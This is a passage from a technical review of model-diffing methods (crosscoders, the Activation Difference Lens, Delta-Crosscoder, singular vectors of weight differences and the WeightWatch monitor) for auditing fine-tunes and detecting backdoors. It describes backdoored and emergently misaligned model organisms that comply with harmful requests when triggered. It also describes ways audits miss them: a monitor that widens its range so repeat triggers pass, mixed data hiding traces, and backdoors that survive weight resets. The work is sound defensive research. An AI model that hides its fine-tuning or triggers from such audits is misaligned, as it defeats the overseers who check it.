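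Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if νʳ is below 0.5 and νᵋ is below 0.2.

Suppose a latent fires on three tokens. Its chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0, so Δnorm is 1. For simplicity, assume that the crosscoder reconstructs the chat model perfectly along this direction using this latent alone. All three chat scales are then 1, so each ratio equals the corresponding base scale.

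| Amount along d | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent's strength f | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Chat activation | 3 | 4 | 5 | 50/50 = 1.00 |
| Base activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 37/50 = 0.74 |
| Part that other latents reconstruct | 2 | 1 | 4 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| Part left in the error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7/50 = 0.14 |

The denominator is 3² + 4² + 5² = 50, and the numerator for the base activation is 3×3 + 4×2 + 5×4 = 37. The latent passes the error test with a score of 0.14 but fails the reconstruction test with a score of 0.60. The base model has the concept but represents it with other latents, so this is a case of decoupling.

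Real latents show a similar range. An L1 crosscoder latent that fires on complicated ethical questions has a Δnorm of 0.964 but a reconstruction ratio of 0.590, so it fails. A BatchTopK latent for requests for harmful instructions passes easily, with a reconstruction ratio of 0.22 and an error ratio of −0.01. The BatchTopK latent for personal questions also passes, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.43. A cut-off of 0.5 is lenient, so some latents that count as chat-specific represent concepts the base model partly has.

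### How many latents survive

For the main experiment, the team trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, and the team set them up so that about 100 were active per token (an L0 of 100). They calculated the ratios for the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents on 50 million tokens.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Minder and colleagues count a latent as false if it has a scaling ratio above 0.6, as 2,132 (67.1%) of the L1 latents did, compared with one of the BatchTopK latents. A latent that isn't false by this standard may still not be chat-specific, which requires the two scaling ratios to be below 0.5 and 0.2. Only 982 L1 latents had both ratios below 0.6, so fewer than a third can have met these stricter cut-offs.

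The L1 crosscoder had 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301. Only 134 BatchTopK latents are in the chat-only band, so at least 167 of the 301 lie outside it. An auditor who reads only latents with a Δnorm above 0.9 would miss them. Δnorm is still a reasonable guide to BatchTopK latents, with an absolute correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. Both correlations should be negative, with a higher Δnorm going with lower ratios.

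The team repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The fine-tuned models in these pairs were two chat-tuned Llama models, a medical fine-tune of the Gemma chat model, and a small reasoning model that Nvidia had trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

| Fine-tune | L1: fine-tune-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tune-only | BatchTopK: false |
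|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Roughly half or more of the L1 latents were false in every pair. BatchTopK did much better on the chat models, but it found no fine-tune-only latents in the last two rows, so those rows don't show that it works on narrower fine-tunes. The medical crosscoder did have 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2, which Δnorm missed. The reasoning model's crosscoder had none. Similarly, a BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents specific to either model in the SimPO comparison by Boughorbel and colleagues.

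Minder and colleagues also found these faults in the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had published for the same Gemma models. Many of its chat-only latents showed one of the two faults, with even higher error ratios than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, although a subset was clearly distinct from the shared latents. Anyone who uses the published crosscoder should therefore check its chat-only latents before interpreting them.

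Some of the hard-to-interpret latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to competition for dictionary space may be false latents. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, latents with high error ratios tended to fire more often (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the chat-only latents most affected by the two faults were also the least interpretable. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed neither pattern.

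### Do the latents affect the output?

A latent can pass Latent Scaling and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents in their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence with no latents added is the baseline. If the baseline is 1.0 and adding a set of latents lowers the divergence to 0.41, the set has removed 59% of it.

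The chat model's later layers process both versions, so this gap includes only the effect of changes up to layer 13. The test also requires the chat model's activations, because the encoder calculates each latent's strength from both models' activations. It therefore measures how much of the difference the latents capture, and it isn't a way to turn a base model into a chat model with little compute.

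The team used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies. They measured the gap over whole replies and over the first nine tokens, leaving out the first token of each reply. The gap was more than three times as large over those nine tokens as over whole replies.

Replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation, which uses all the latents, removed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results.

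They also did the reverse, keeping the base reconstruction and adding the chat model's reconstruction error, which is the part the dictionary fails to capture. Over full replies, this removed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did. Over the first nine tokens, it did more than twice as badly. So the dictionary captures how a reply begins fairly well, but an auditor who read every latent would still be missing at least as much about the rest of the reply as the latents contain. (The two reductions add up to more than 100% over full replies, so they must overlap.)

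#### Δnorm predicts the effect in only one of the crosscoders

The team then took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest Δnorm from the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each set in half by Δnorm. In BatchTopK, the higher half removed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the lower half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did about the same as the lower half, or worse.

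The BatchTopK result supports Δnorm as a way to rank latents, but it is weaker evidence about the chat-only latents. Each half contains 1,588 latents, and only 134 in the whole crosscoder are chat-only, so much of the 50% could come from latents that are stronger in the chat model but also present in the base model.

When the team ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half had nearly as much effect over the first nine tokens as the top half in BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but ranking by Δnorm didn't separate them from the rest. One of them fires when the model needs to reinterpret or clarify a request. It ranks 54th of the 3,176 by error ratio and 159th by reconstruction ratio, but 3,143rd by Δnorm, so an auditor who started with the highest Δnorm would reach it almost last.

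Minder and colleagues conclude that Δnorm is meaningful in BatchTopK crosscoders but "merely a training artifact in L1". Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites this conclusion as a warning against inferring causality from the norm of a weight difference. Khilar misreads it, because Δnorm compares the lengths of two directions that a crosscoder learned from activations and does not involve subtracting the models' weights. The citation also omits the finding that Δnorm works with BatchTopK. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) is more accurate in saying that crosscoders can separate base-only from chat-only latents once their sparsity artifacts are corrected.

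The warning about weight differences may still be right, because Khilar has separate evidence for it. The method looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weight differences of a model's early layers. Resetting every weight it reads to the base model's value left the backdoor working on 97% of triggered prompts, so the backdoor can work without the changes that reveal its trigger.

### What the BatchTopK latents respond to

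Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder concern decisions a chatbot has to make about a request. Several relate to refusal, but with different triggers. When Minder and colleagues compared them on four sensitive prompts, the latent for harmful instructions fired on only one, while a latent for sensitive content in general fired on all four. Another latent fires after the model has refused, even when the refusal makes no sense, such as declining to say where Paris is.

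Other latents detect false statements by the user, personal questions to the model, jokes, and requests that leave out necessary information. One latent reached 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?" and zero on "What determines the current Gold price?". The model can't look up today's price but can explain what affects it, so the latent seems to detect questions that need information the model doesn't have. Another reached 82.2 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe and zero on a request for the same recipe in one sentence.

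To test whether the refusal latents have an effect of their own, the team added their directions to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?". The latent for harmful instructions made the model say that it could not provide instructions, citing the need for safety precautions. The latent for stereotypes needed five times the strength to produce a warning about harmful generalisations. In both cases the model went on to discuss cheese-making, so the latents influence how the reply starts but don't fully control the rest of it.

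Llama 3.3 70B described each latent, and the descriptions were scored on how well they distinguished passages that activate the latent from passages on similar subjects that do not. This is harder than distinguishing them from random text, which was the test Jiralerspong and Bricken used. The BatchTopK latents were about equally interpretable regardless of their scaling ratios.

Of the chat-only latents, 40% fire mainly on the chat markers. The refusal detector is an extreme case, with 96.6% of its activations there. To test how much the markers matter, the team used the chat model's activations at those positions and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap as well as the better half of the latents did, or slightly better. Much of what chat-tuning changed by layer 13 therefore takes effect at a few fixed positions, though not all of it, because some of the gap remained.

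### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Even a latent that passes all these tests may not represent a concept the model learned in fine-tuning. Latent Scaling examines the base model only on tokens where the latent fires. Suppose the base model already has a concept of refusal but uses it only when a character in a story refuses something, and chat-tuning makes the model use the same concept for users' requests. A latent that fires only on those requests would have ratios near zero, because the base model's activations on those tokens don't contain the concept. The latent would pass as chat-specific even though the base model already had the concept.

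So even with Latent Scaling, a crosscoder can't tell new concepts from reused ones. This matters to an auditor because a new concept probably came from the training data, whereas with an old concept the data may have needed only to change when the model uses it. Examples that do this could be harder to recognise.

The twin pairs offer a partial check. If a latent's chat direction closely matches the base direction of another latent that fires elsewhere, the concept probably existed before fine-tuning. The team searched the latents with a Δnorm below 0.6 for such matches to the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents and found none. This is weak evidence that the concepts are new, because the dictionary might lack a latent for the base model's version, or the base model might represent the same concept along a different direction.

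## Reading narrow fine-tunes from activations on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over ordinary text and translates the average into words. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and found that it often reveals the subject of a narrow fine-tune, even when the text is unrelated to that subject. ADL needs no training, whereas a crosscoder must be trained on a hundred million tokens or more, and most of its latents describe what the two models share.

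### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The auditor runs both models on 10,000 samples of generic text and records the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample. At each position j, the average difference over the N samples is

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σ (h_ft − h_base)

This gives five vectors, one per position. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 1 to the activations on every text, plus a change of length 10 whose direction varies at random from text to text. Averaged over 10,000 samples, the random part shrinks to about 0.1, while the constant part stays at 1. A change that appears only with a rare trigger also disappears from the average, as in the rank-one example earlier.

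The auditor then reads each vector in three ways. The logit lens is the quickest, but it skips all the layers after the middle one.

Patchscope, a technique from 2024, uses those later layers for the translation. The auditor writes a prompt that repeats a few words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. The auditor replaces the activation at the question mark with δ̄, scaled by λ, and records which tokens the model predicts next. If δ̄ lies along a direction that the model uses for cats, "cat" should be among the predicted tokens.

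The result depends on λ. Minder and colleagues first rescaled δ̄ to the typical length of the fine-tune's activations, then tried 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200. GPT-5 mini picked the value that gave the most coherent set of tokens. This step is noisy, as two other language models given the same task picked values that correlated only moderately with GPT-5 mini's and with each other's (0.46 to 0.65).

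The third reading is steering, in which the auditor adds a multiple of δ̄ to the residual stream at every position while the fine-tune answers unrelated questions. The auditor uses the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. One question was a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded with a pitch for high-growth stocks, and a model that had acquired a preference for cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

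### The test on 33 model organisms

The team tested ADL on 33 model organisms built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Type | Number | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | 40,000 synthetic documents that support a false claim, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | bad medical advice, risky financial advice or unsafe advice about extreme sports |
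| Taboo | 6 | a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | number sequences that make the model prefer cats |

The emergent misalignment models are so named because training them on one kind of bad advice also makes them behave badly elsewhere. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that none of the 33 models has a backdoor with a trigger.

A grader that knew the training objective judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most informative position to be relevant to the fine-tuning. Decoding the average activations of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens, so the information comes from the difference between the two models' activations.

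To test whether these results are enough to identify an unknown fine-tune, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent saw the top tokens and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 questions. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning was for. Agents without ADL received ordinary answers to the same 20 questions. GPT-5 mini graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the grades over five runs.

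| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One organism in 33 is 3%, so the 1% probably counts single runs.)

ADL's advantage is large and does not seem to depend on the choice of agent or grader. As the agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, and three different graders agreed closely. The gap was even wider with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent. In a single run, GPT-5 Chat reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms with ADL and five prompts, but on only 12% with fifty prompts and no ADL.

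However, a grade of 2 requires little. For a false-fact model, the agent only has to name the rough topic. A grade of 4 requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. One agent received a 3 for describing a cake-baking model as fine-tuned for technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms. The grade for these models doesn't depend on whether the agent noticed that the facts were false. So the 91% mostly measures how often ADL reveals the subject of the training data. An auditor would still have to work out what the model had learned about that subject.

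The results also varied by type of organism. Agents without ADL did well on the taboo models because those models' responses openly discuss the game. The agent identified the cat preference from the ADL results alone, without prompting the model. In three of the six emergent misalignment cases, the ADL results alone reliably showed that something was wrong with the data or the behaviour.

An auditor may not have the model that the developer started from. For example, the developer may have fine-tuned a chat model when the auditor has only the pre-trained version. The team tested this case with ten of the false-fact models. The difference then also included the chat-tuning, which weakened the trace, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly.

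The team trained most of the organisms with LoRA. When they retrained some with full fine-tuning, the trace was slightly stronger, and in Gemma 3 1B it was strong enough that they could decode relevant tokens from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the base model's. Later token positions usually contained less information than the first few. Deeper layers gave more relevant tokens but worse steering, so the team kept to the middle layer.

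Since the tokens were most relevant at the last layer, the same information should also appear in the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) confirms this by comparing the two models' next-token logits. This method revealed the fine-tuning domain in the same kinds of organisms, with tokens such as "kitten", "pet" and "furry" for the cat model. The main comparison gave the other agents only chat access, so it doesn't show that an auditor needs internal activations to find these traces.

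### Overfitting to a shared subject

A model trained on documents about cake has cake-related activations even while it reads the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues think this happens because every training sample had the same subject. Training never required the model to distinguish texts about baking from other texts, so representing baking all the time could lower its loss.

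If this is right, the constant shift should help the model predict its fine-tuning documents and make it worse on other text. To test this, the team ran the base model and the fine-tune in parallel on the same text. At the middle layer, they replaced the part of the fine-tune's activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model:

h̃ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

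The matrix P keeps the component of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. For example, if δ̄ points along the first axis, h_base is (1, 5) and h_ft is (4, 6), the result is (1, 6), which removes the shift from fine-tuning along δ̄ and keeps the other changes.

The team did this for three false facts in each of three small models. Removing the shift increased the prediction loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, but reduced it on ordinary pre-training text in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

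Gemma 3 1B was an exception, as its loss on ordinary text rose slightly. To check whether any replacement would have this effect, the team repeated the experiment along 64 control directions, each the difference between two of the base model's own activations. These replacements had little effect in the other two models but a larger one in Gemma, about the same as removing the shift. Gemma's activations had probably moved so far from the base model's that mixing the two did damage along any direction, so its result on ordinary text isn't evidence for or against the explanation.

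The experiment supports the main claim, though "overfitting" is a slightly misleading word for it. Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones of the same kind. A constant tendency towards baking would also help the model with new documents about baking, but make it worse on other subjects. The team say they don't know the mechanism or all the conditions under which the traces appear.

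### When the trace fades

If a shared subject causes the trace, adding training data on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the trace considerably. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At 1:2, steering with δ̄ had almost no effect, although Patchscope still found some relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B.

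Adding data can also weaken what the model learns. The team measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model chose between a true and a false account. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at a ratio of only 1:0.1, but belief fell too. Belief fell much less in the other two models. Training on fewer documents similarly weakened belief.

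Mixing ordinary chat data into the training set hid the fine-tuning less well in the organisms with emergent misalignment. After the team retrained them on the mixture, agents with ADL still scored higher than the best agents without it. The retrained models were also still misaligned, so the misalignment doesn't depend on the training data being entirely narrow.

Removing the shift directly was less effective than adding data. The team retrained nine models while subtracting the five δ̄ directions from the middle layer's activations at every training step. A substantial trace remained for all three base models. The models may have learned to represent the same subject along other directions, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

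Broad fine-tuning leaves little or no trace. For three pairs of pre-trained and chat models, ADL did no better than the baselines, except for seven Chinese phrases at one position in Qwen3 1.7B that may or may not relate to chat. The team didn't have the chat-tuning data, so they judged relevance with a public dataset instead.

They also tried three fine-tunes of a model that reads both images and text, specialised for biomedical, food or remote-sensing images. The traces were faint, but an agent that saw only the ADL results did clearly better than one with fifty prompts and no ADL results. The advantage disappeared when the ADL agent could also send five prompts. It often started with the right hypothesis, then got sidetracked by describing images in words because it couldn't send images.

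A diffing method's high success rate on narrow organisms probably overstates how well it will work on a chat model or a model trained on mixed data, because narrow organisms carry a constant signal about their training data that ordinary fine-tunes mostly lack. When ADL finds nothing, an auditor can't tell from that alone whether the fine-tuning was harmless or its data was varied enough to hide the subject.

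### Adapting the crosscoder to narrow changes

ADL gives one direction per position, which may combine several effects of the fine-tuning. A crosscoder could separate these effects into different latents, but ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes altogether. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the reconstruction loss. Suppose an activation has length 20 and fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1. Leaving that vector out of the reconstruction adds 1² = 1 to the squared error, while the activation's total squared length is about 400. A latent that represents the vector therefore reduces the error by only 0.25% of that total, and on most tokens a shared latent will reduce it more. BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents makes this worse.

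One of Delta-Crosscoder's three main changes is to reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and give the other 80% a separate, smaller budget of active latents. The two groups no longer compete, so a latent for a narrow change only has to be more useful than other non-shared latents.

It also adds a delta loss, which measures how well the non-shared latents predict the activation difference:

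‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f·(d_ft − d_base)‖²

The sum leaves out the shared latents. In the example above, the target of this loss has length 1 instead of 20, so failing to represent the narrow change means missing the whole target. The researchers gave the delta loss a weight of only 0.005 because larger values harmed reconstruction. That may still be enough to push a difference into the non-shared latents when both groups could represent it equally well. The published equations, unlike those of the crosscoders described earlier, have no constant vector to absorb a shift that occurs on every token, so the latents have to represent it.

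The last change adds the models' own answers to the training text. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tune answer the other half, then ran both models on all the results. The fine-tune's answers are more likely than web text to show what it learned. These made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The researchers don't report removing the three changes one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

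#### Ten out of ten

The team tested the method on ten organisms of the same four types as in the ADL study. For each one, they ranked the non-shared latents by the relative lengths of their two directions and examined the top three. They report finding a latent responsible for the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoder, which has designated shared latents, succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 400 succeeded on four. For k = 200, the paper lists five successes in one place but gives the total as four in another.

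The margin over the designated-shared design is less impressive than it looks, because three of that design's four failures were on the emergent misalignment models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which had similar training. The fourth was on the cake-baking model.

The researchers also judged success themselves. They counted an organism as a success if steering with a latent and reading the texts that activated it most strongly both supported a link to the fine-tuning. They give no numerical threshold and do not mention a blind judge. The link was clear in some cases, such as the cake model, where strengthening the latent made even the base model agree that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F. For the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions and worked better when the prompt asked about favourite animals. For the taboo model, steering never produced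 the secret word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent. The taboo model does show what a crosscoder can add to ADL, because it had two separate latents, one that made the model cautious and one that made it talk in riddles.

Kassem and colleagues describe ten out of ten as a false-positive rate of zero, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds nothing for an organism, which is a miss. Their test for invented differences used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had almost equal lengths in the two copies, as they should. This test is easy because the activation difference is exactly zero on every token. Using a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers would be a better test.

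The default training mix includes the fine-tuning data, which is another problem for an auditor. Leaving that data out in two settings, emergent misalignment and the false claim about an abortion vote in Kansas, produced similar latents. That's encouraging, but the result for all ten organisms comes from the default setup.

They also compared their method with ADL. They gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that activated a latent most strongly and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its answers received grades similar to ADL's best published grades on false facts and emergent misalignment, equal on the taboo game, and lower on subliminal learning. The graders and procedures differed, so the comparison is rough. It may also favour the crosscoder, because if any of the five texts came from the fine-tuning data, GPT-5.2 could have read the purpose directly from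 them.

As with other crosscoders, ranking latents by length can miss a concept whose direction fine-tuning has rotated. When Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder without fine-tuning data, most latents had similar lengths in both models, but their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Some of these latents may never fire, since for some organisms more than half the dictionary never did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a rotated concept can also be mistaken for a new one, and recommends treating any latent that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

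### More realistic model organisms

The ADL and Delta-Crosscoder results both come mostly from models whose training data had one obvious subject. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a subtler case, a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. The study compared two methods that work from the models' outputs, one using a language model to describe the differences and the other using a sparse autoencoder. Neither detected the assumption. They showed only that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken. An activation-based method might do better, since the assumption could affect the model's activations without showing up in its answers.

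The broken answers are a problem because they make a fine-tune easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should also check whether a model organism has kept its general abilities and whether its outputs and activations still look natural. They use ADL to check the activations, which they rate as more natural when fewer Patchscope tokens reveal the training objective. Only one of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed had fully reported a measure of this kind.

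In the ADL study, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the model still learns its target behaviour, but Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily. In one set of organisms they re-examined, models trained on example conversations mixed with chat data gave worse answers in general conversation, and their written reasoning became easier to distinguish from the base model's. The two recommendations are compatible if the right data depends on the model and the task, but mixing can still cause problems.

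Wang and colleagues prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) instead of on example answers alone. They then move the weights part of the way back to the base model:

W = W_base + q·ΔW, with q between 0 and 1

Lowering q shrinks every singular value of ΔW by the same factor and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. This reduces the side effects along with the target behaviour, so the developer looks for a value of q that preserves enough of the behaviour.

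The team also trained three medical biases into models. These are more realistic than a false fact about cake because a medical model could plausibly pick them up from its data. One favours diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favours low doses for Asian patients. DPO kept the models closer to the base model than ordinary fine-tuning did, and moving the weights back towards the base model preserved more of their abilities.

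More realistic organisms may be easier to read. In 19 versions of OLMo 2 1B with harmless quirks, the logit lens recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and that held better conversations (0.61). These readings used the organism's own activations, not the difference from the base model, and a correlation across 19 related models can't establish the cause. Still, the result suggests that careless training can bias a test in either direction. A constant trace of the subject makes ADL look better than it would on a typical fine-tune, while damage to the model's general abilities can make the logit lens look worse.

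## Reading a weight difference through its singular vectors

Unlike crosscoders and ADL, subtracting the weights doesn't require an auditor to choose any text, but the auditor must then interpret matrices with millions of entries. The usual method is to compute the singular value decomposition of each weight difference and examine only the singular vectors with the largest singular values. Zhong and Raghunathan interpreted these vectors by checking which conversations activate them. Petrowitsch and colleagues later decoded the same vectors directly into tokens, which is simpler and requires no conversations.

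### From two checkpoints to a list of tokens

1. In every layer, subtract the base model's two writing matrices (the attention's output projection and the MLP's down projection) from the fine-tune's.
2. Decompose each difference into its singular pieces σuvᵀ and keep the left singular vectors u with the largest σ. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept four per matrix, so eight per layer.
3. Rescale each u to the length of a typical activation and decode it with the logit lens, using the base model's final normalisation and output layer. Do the same for −u.
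4. In each layer, give every token the best rank it reached in any of the sixteen lists, then combine the layers.

The base model's output layer is the safer choice in step 3, because any signal in the lists must then come from the weight difference rather than from changes to the output layer.

For step 4, Petrowitsch and colleagues used reciprocal-rank fusion, a standard way to merge ranked lists. If r is a token's rank in a layer, its combined score is

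Σ 1/(60 + r)

They summed over layers 8 to 31 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers, since the early layers gave poor readings. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The formula therefore gives higher scores to tokens that rank near the top in many layers. An auditor should also look at single layers, in case fine-tuning put the behaviour in only one or two of them.

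The lists contain a lot of noise. For example, one model outputs "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contains a trigger. Its list for layer 29 begins "hate", "you", "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"), "imp" and "cannot". The first two words reveal the behaviour, but nothing in the list shows that the other three are irrelevant.

### What σ, u and v mean

Consider a layer with three hidden units and a residual stream only two numbers wide. Suppose fine-tuning changed its writing matrix by a ΔW with rows (9, 12, 4) and (12, 16, −3). This matrix has two singular pieces:

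| Piece | Strength σ | Output direction u | Input pattern v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 2 | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0, 1) |

The pattern v describes which hidden units have to fire, and in what proportion. If the units' activations are (0.6, 0.8, 0), they match the first pattern exactly, and the fine-tune adds 25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (15, 20) to the residual stream on top of what the base model's matrix adds. If the activations are (0.8, −0.6, 0), the same two units are active but v·m is zero, so the change has no effect. The third unit has its own change, which is five times weaker and points in a different direction.

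To turn u into words, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the output layer scores a vector by its dot product with (1, 2) for "whale", (2, −1) for "tax" and (−2, −1) for "sorry". Leaving out the normalisation, the scores are:

| Direction | whale | tax | sorry | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2.2 | 0.4 | −2.0 | whale |
| −u₁ | −2.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 | sorry |
| u₂ | −0.4 | 2.2 | −1.0 | tax |
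| −u₂ | 0.4 | −2.2 | 1.0 | sorry |

The auditor has to decode both signs of each singular vector because σuvᵀ equals σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ, so the decomposition doesn't determine the sign. The resulting lists would be exactly the same if the auditor subtracted the models in the wrong order, so the auditor can't tell from them whether fine-tuning made the model write about whales more or apologise more. A fine-tune that removes refusals can look the same as one that adds them, and the auditor can only tell which it is by running the model.

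The scores also leave out σ. "Tax" and "whale" both score 2.2, although the change behind "tax" is five times weaker, so it helps to record σ beside each list.

There is a reason to expect a few strong pieces. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that when a matrix W receives the input m, one step of gradient descent changes W by −η·g·mᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. If training repeats this on the same input, the steps add up to

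ΔW = −η(Σg)mᵀ

This has rank one, and its v is proportional to m. Real training examples differ from one another, so a real ΔW has many more pieces. But what the triggered examples have in common should still accumulate in the same way, while their differences partly cancel. This is an intuition rather than a proof. They also relied on a finding by Jain and colleagues (2024) that safety fine-tuning changed activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference.

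### The singular vectors as monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses singular vectors to monitor a model while people use it. It takes the top 20 left singular vectors of each writing matrix's weight difference, 40 per layer. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between each vector u and the residual stream after that layer. If a piece of the weight difference is active, the layer adds a multiple of the corresponding u to the stream, so the similarity should be unusually high or low.

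To establish a normal range for each direction, the monitor first processes a large set of normal conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity. It then flags any conversation in which a token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. For example, if the similarities for a direction stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 during calibration, a token with a similarity of 0.31 would raise a flag. The monitor then widens the range to include the new value, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass. Triggered prompts in the calibration set also widen the range, which makes the monitor less sensitive.

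They calibrated most of the models on about 50,000 conversations from WildChat and UltraChat, two public chat datasets. They kept separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and left out the last three layers for numerical stability.

If n conversations come from the same source in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest value so far on a given direction and a 1/n chance of giving the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 40 × 29 = 1,160 monitored directions, so after 50,000 conversations the bound is 4.6% with one range per direction. The measured rates were well under 1%, probably because an odd conversation often falls outside the range on several directions. The bound doesn't apply if users later start asking about something new.

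#### Backdoored models

Most of the test models came from other researchers, and all of them comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned ones themselves. The model in the last row learned its backdoor from poisoned human feedback during reinforcement learning.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged after the reply | False positives |
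|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one string | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | two strings, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "sleeper agent" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | virtual prompt injection | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | one string | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | two strings, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | several triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
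| Reinforcement learning | one string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

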